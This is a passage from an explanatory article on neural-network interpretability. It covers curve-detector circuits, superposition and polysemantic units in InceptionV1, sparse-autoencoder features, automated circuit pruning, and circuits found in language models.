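For the curve detectors, g on the left rotates the image and g on the right moves the activations to other units. Suppose the ten units were evenly spaced, 36 degrees apart, and their activations for one curve were (5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). After the image turns by 36 degrees, the activations would be (1, 5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). This is only approximately true of the real family, because the spacing is uneven and some orientations have no unit.

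The symmetry of the units requires a symmetry of the weights. If T rotates both the earlier unit a and the later unit b, then

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)),

once the spatial grid has been rotated as well. Ten units in each of two layers have 100 grids between them, but with perfect symmetry only ten of these would differ by more than a rotation. A person who understands how one curve detector works therefore understands most of the family. To show the pattern, the researchers chose four curve detectors with especially clean weights and even spacing, so the others will fit it less well.

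Weights can also remove the dependence on orientation. Curve detectors of every orientation excite a circle unit, each from the position where its part of the circle would be. A similar pattern appears in several successive layers, where small curve detectors combine into small circle detectors and large ones into large circle detectors.

### Setting the weights by hand

If the account of the curve circuit is right, someone should be able to write the weights without copying them. The researchers did this with a small Python program. In a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah said the program filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers. The resulting circuit has around 50,000 parameters.

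*Curve Circuits* compares artificial curve units with trained ones by showing both drawn curves of many radii and orientations. It reports that the artificial units approximate the trained ones across this range but are less tolerant of changes in colour and texture.

This is stronger evidence than any picture, since a vague or mistaken account of the circuit would not have produced working weights. It shows that the described steps are enough to detect drawn curves with about the right tuning, though the trained network may also use other steps. *Zoom In* mentions many smaller weights whose role nobody understood, and some of them probably give the trained units their tolerance of colour and texture. Photographs vary in both, so agreement on drawings can't establish that the hand-set units could replace the trained ones in the network.

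### The same curves in other networks

There was much less evidence for universality in 2020. Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG-19 and a residual network, and in networks trained on photographs of places. They called this evidence anecdotal.

Earlier work had found strongly correlated units in different networks, but correlated units can detect different things. For example, a unit for fur texture in one network and a unit for dogs' bodies in another would be highly correlated on photographs. Demonstrating universality would require carefully characterising a feature in several networks, doing the same for the features it connects to, and then finding the same pattern of weights between them.

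Olah and Cammarata's group also made a prediction about an unusual network they trained, a model loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half of the units had to come in 16 rotated copies. They made no effort to tune it, so its accuracy was very poor, but its version of mixed3b still contained curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for fur that parts in a particular direction. The rotated copies are no evidence of universality because the architecture guaranteed them, but it did not require any of the copied units to detect curves.

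Olah also noted apparent exceptions in the same 2020 talk, saying that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed largely not to form features that people could understand. Universality may therefore hold for image classifiers trained on varied photographs but not for networks trained only on a narrow set of images.

### Left-facing and right-facing dogs

Circuits deeper in InceptionV1 detect whole objects. Many of the network's units respond to parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues found that, for several layers, units for dogs facing left and units for dogs facing right form two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other. A later unit then responds to both. A simpler circuit could also detect a dog's head in any pose, by adding up evidence for fur, eyes and a snout wherever they are.

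In simplified form, let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and let

L = ReLU(l - r), R = ReLU(r - l), head = L + R.

A clear left-facing head (l = 1, r = 0) gives 1, and so does a clear right-facing one. A jumble of parts with l = 1 and r = 1 gives 0. Adding the evidence would give 2 for the jumble, twice as much as for a real head. Olah and colleagues say the circuit has properties like those of XOR, a logical function that is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The trained weights do not follow these equations exactly.

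The positions of the weights also make sense. In units that detect a head with a neck, the weights from head detectors are positive only on the side where the head should be. In the unit that combines both directions, the weights from the left-facing and right-facing head detectors extend to different sides of the centre, so the snouts end up in the same place.

Olah reported that removing the unit for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. A circuit should allow this kind of prediction. The most informative comparison is with animals facing left, which the removal should hardly affect if the two pathways are separate.

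### A car detector spread over dog units

Mixed4c contains a unit that detects cars. Its weights from the previous layer are positive for windows in the upper part of its filter and for wheels in the lower part, and it also receives input from a car-body detector. The car unit has strong connections to several units in mixed4d that mainly detect dogs, although one would expect that layer to contain a similar or better car detector instead.

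Olah and colleagues explain this mixing by superposition. The network had a unit for cars alone before it mixed that unit's output with other features, so the mixing can't simply be a failure to tell cars from dogs. They suggest that it lets the network use fewer units, as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

A small invented example shows how a later layer could still separate them. Suppose three units each respond to a different kind of dog with an activation of 1, and a car activates all three. The next layer could compute

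car = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ - 2)

first kind of dog = ReLU(u₁ - u₂ - u₃).

A dog of the first kind gives the activations (1, 0, 0), so the car output is 0 and the dog output is 1. A car gives (1, 1, 1), so the car output is 1 and the dog output is 0. So the three units can represent four things. But if the dog stands in front of the car, the activations add up to (2, 1, 1). The car output is then 2 and the dog output is 0, so the network fails to detect the dog.

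Later work on interference weights suggests that strong connections in a network with superposition can be side effects that serve no purpose. Some of the weights from the car unit to the dog units may therefore not help the network recognise cars. One could test this by removing only the car unit's contribution to those dog units and measuring how well the network still classifies cars.

Units that mix several meanings make circuits very hard to read. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, a single grid of weights covers 25 possible connections between meanings, which nobody can read separately. *Zoom In* called these polysemantic units a major challenge and expressed hope that someone would find a way to "unfold" them into separate features.

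### Curve features that no unit represents

Sparse autoencoders offered such a way, and the curve detectors were a natural place to try it. The tuning plot for the ten units in mixed3b has two large gaps and some smaller ones between neighbouring orientations. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues had suggested that "double curve" units, which respond to curves in two very different orientations, helped fill these gaps.

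Gorton used the same kinds of drawn curves to test the directions of an autoencoder trained on the 5×5 branch, where most of the curve units are. Some directions closely matched the known units. Others responded to orientations that fell between the peaks of the individual curve detectors. A catalogue of the network's units would therefore miss information that the network carried about these orientations.

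It is still uncertain how many curve features the network has. Orientation varies continuously, and the autoencoder had 768 directions for 96 units, enough to place several between any two known ones. A larger autoencoder might find more. The new directions show that the activations distinguish curves at these intermediate orientations, but the exact boundaries between curve features may come from the autoencoder rather than the network.

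Gorton also decomposed one of the double curve units, number 359. Of the three directions with the largest weights on it, two each responded to a single curve, one for each of the unit's orientations, but the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that this was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more with higher sparsity penalties. The double curve direction then grew weaker and the two single-curve directions grew stronger.

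An example shows why the penalty has this effect. Suppose a left curve activates units 359 and A by 1 each, and a right curve activates units 359 and B by 1 each. If an autoencoder learned one direction per unit, each curve would need two directions with a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2. If it learned one direction per curve, each curve would need a single direction with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, assuming all directions have a length of 1. Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, and its advantage grows with the weight of the penalty.

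The calculation gives the same answer whether or not the network uses the two curves as separate features. Gorton's result is as expected if unit 359 holds two features in superposition, but a strong penalty could also split a single feature. Distinguishing these possibilities would require checking whether later units respond differently to the two curves.

Gorton presented these findings as selected examples from a very early report. Gorton thought they represented a general trend but did not try to show this systematically. Showing how far the method solves the problem would require counting how many polysemantic units split into clear features and how many do not.

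### Extracting circuits automatically

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 units, so this approach could never cover the whole network. It also depends on which connections a person chooses to draw. Hamblin and colleagues point out that a diagram of window, wheel and body units feeding into a car unit leaves out all the car unit's other connections and doesn't show how much of its behaviour would remain without them.

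Their pruning method, whose scores an earlier section explained, turns this into a problem that a computer can work on. Among all circuits with at most κ grids of weights, they look for the one that minimises

Σ |f(x) - f*(x)|,

where f(x) is the unit's activation for image x in the full network and f*(x) is its activation in the circuit. They do not retrain the circuit, because a retrained one might compute the activations in a new way. There are more than 10⁴³ ways to choose 13 grids from 12,864, so nobody can try them all, which is why the researchers rely on scores.

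They extracted circuits for all 896 units in the last three convolutional layers of a version of AlexNet trained to push whole grids towards zero. With half of the relevant grids removed, every unit's activations still had a correlation above 0.99 with the originals. Large differences between units appeared when a fifth or less of the grids remained.

Correlation is a lenient test because it ignores scale. If a circuit gives activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 where the network gives 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is perfect. Rescaling easily recovers the original values, as the researchers note, but the next layer would not rescale them by itself. When the researchers later extracted circuits for particular groups of images, they measured the difference in activation directly and compared circuits where that difference was below 15% of the average.

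The method can also test an idea about how a unit works. One unit in AlexNet's fourth layer responds to concentric circles. Hamblin and colleagues drew quarter-circle arcs of many sizes and orientations and extracted the circuit for a single arc that activated the unit strongly. The circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same orientation but no longer responded to arcs at other orientations. A circuit for an arc at a different orientation showed the same pattern. The two circuits shared less than 10% of all the grids that either used.

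This agrees with how InceptionV1 assembles circles from curves of different orientations. The unit responded negatively to right-angled corners, and separate circuits produced this inhibition for different corner angles. The unit's connections therefore suppress it for squares as well as activating it for circles. But this is only one unit, and each circuit came from a single drawing, so the circuits may leave out connections that matter for circles in photographs.

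*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* uses pruning to find circuits for whole categories instead of hidden units. Its score, circuit substitution accuracy, measures how well a circuit preserves the function of an output unit. Half of the circuits needed at most 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score. Overlap between circuits for different categories ranged from less than 1% to more than 99%.

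Removing connections often raised the score. At its peak, the score was typically 188% of the full network's, with only 13.3% of the connections left. The researchers suggest that the full network contains pathways that inhibit one another, and that pruning removes this inhibition. If so, the best-scoring circuit describes the network poorly, because it leaves out inhibition that is part of the network's computation. A faithful circuit should reproduce the network's mistakes too.

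More recent vision work has begun to use learned directions instead of units. A direction that stands for one feature is easier to label than a polysemantic unit. One example from 2025 is Bozoukov's path from animals in mixed4b to fur and legs in mixed4d, described earlier.

### Circuits in language models

The same change let researchers extend the study of circuits to language models, where single units had proved especially unreliable. They train a sparse autoencoder or similar model on a language model's activations, label each learned feature by the texts that activate it, and then look for connections between features.

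In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, including Olah, introduced attribution graphs, which are circuits for one particular input text. They replace part of the language model with a substitute made of learned features. They also hold fixed the model's attention pattern, which determines how information moves between positions in the text. The remaining effect of one feature on another is then linear, and its size is

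activation of the earlier feature × weight to the later feature.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues used this same product to trace unit 379's activations back to mixed3a. For a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph included features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. The substitute model may reach an answer differently from the original, so the researchers suppress features in the original and check that its output changes as the graph predicts.

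An attribution graph is less general than the curve circuit because it holds for a single text, while the weights between curve detectors apply to every image. Given a different prompt, the language model may use other features to reach a similar answer. Some of the structure found in vision also appears in language models, where families of features can together cover a continuous quantity, such as the position within a line of text, much as the curve detectors cover orientation.

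Gao and colleagues (2025) returned to single units in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They pruned the language models described earlier, whose weights are mostly zero, to find the smallest part that could do a narrow task. Hamblin and colleagues' specially trained AlexNet was a mild version of the same idea.

One of these tasks was to close quoted text in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. In its circuit, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's output to the end of the text. Such a circuit is small enough to check connection by connection, like the early curve circuits. However, Gao and colleagues struggled to keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights.
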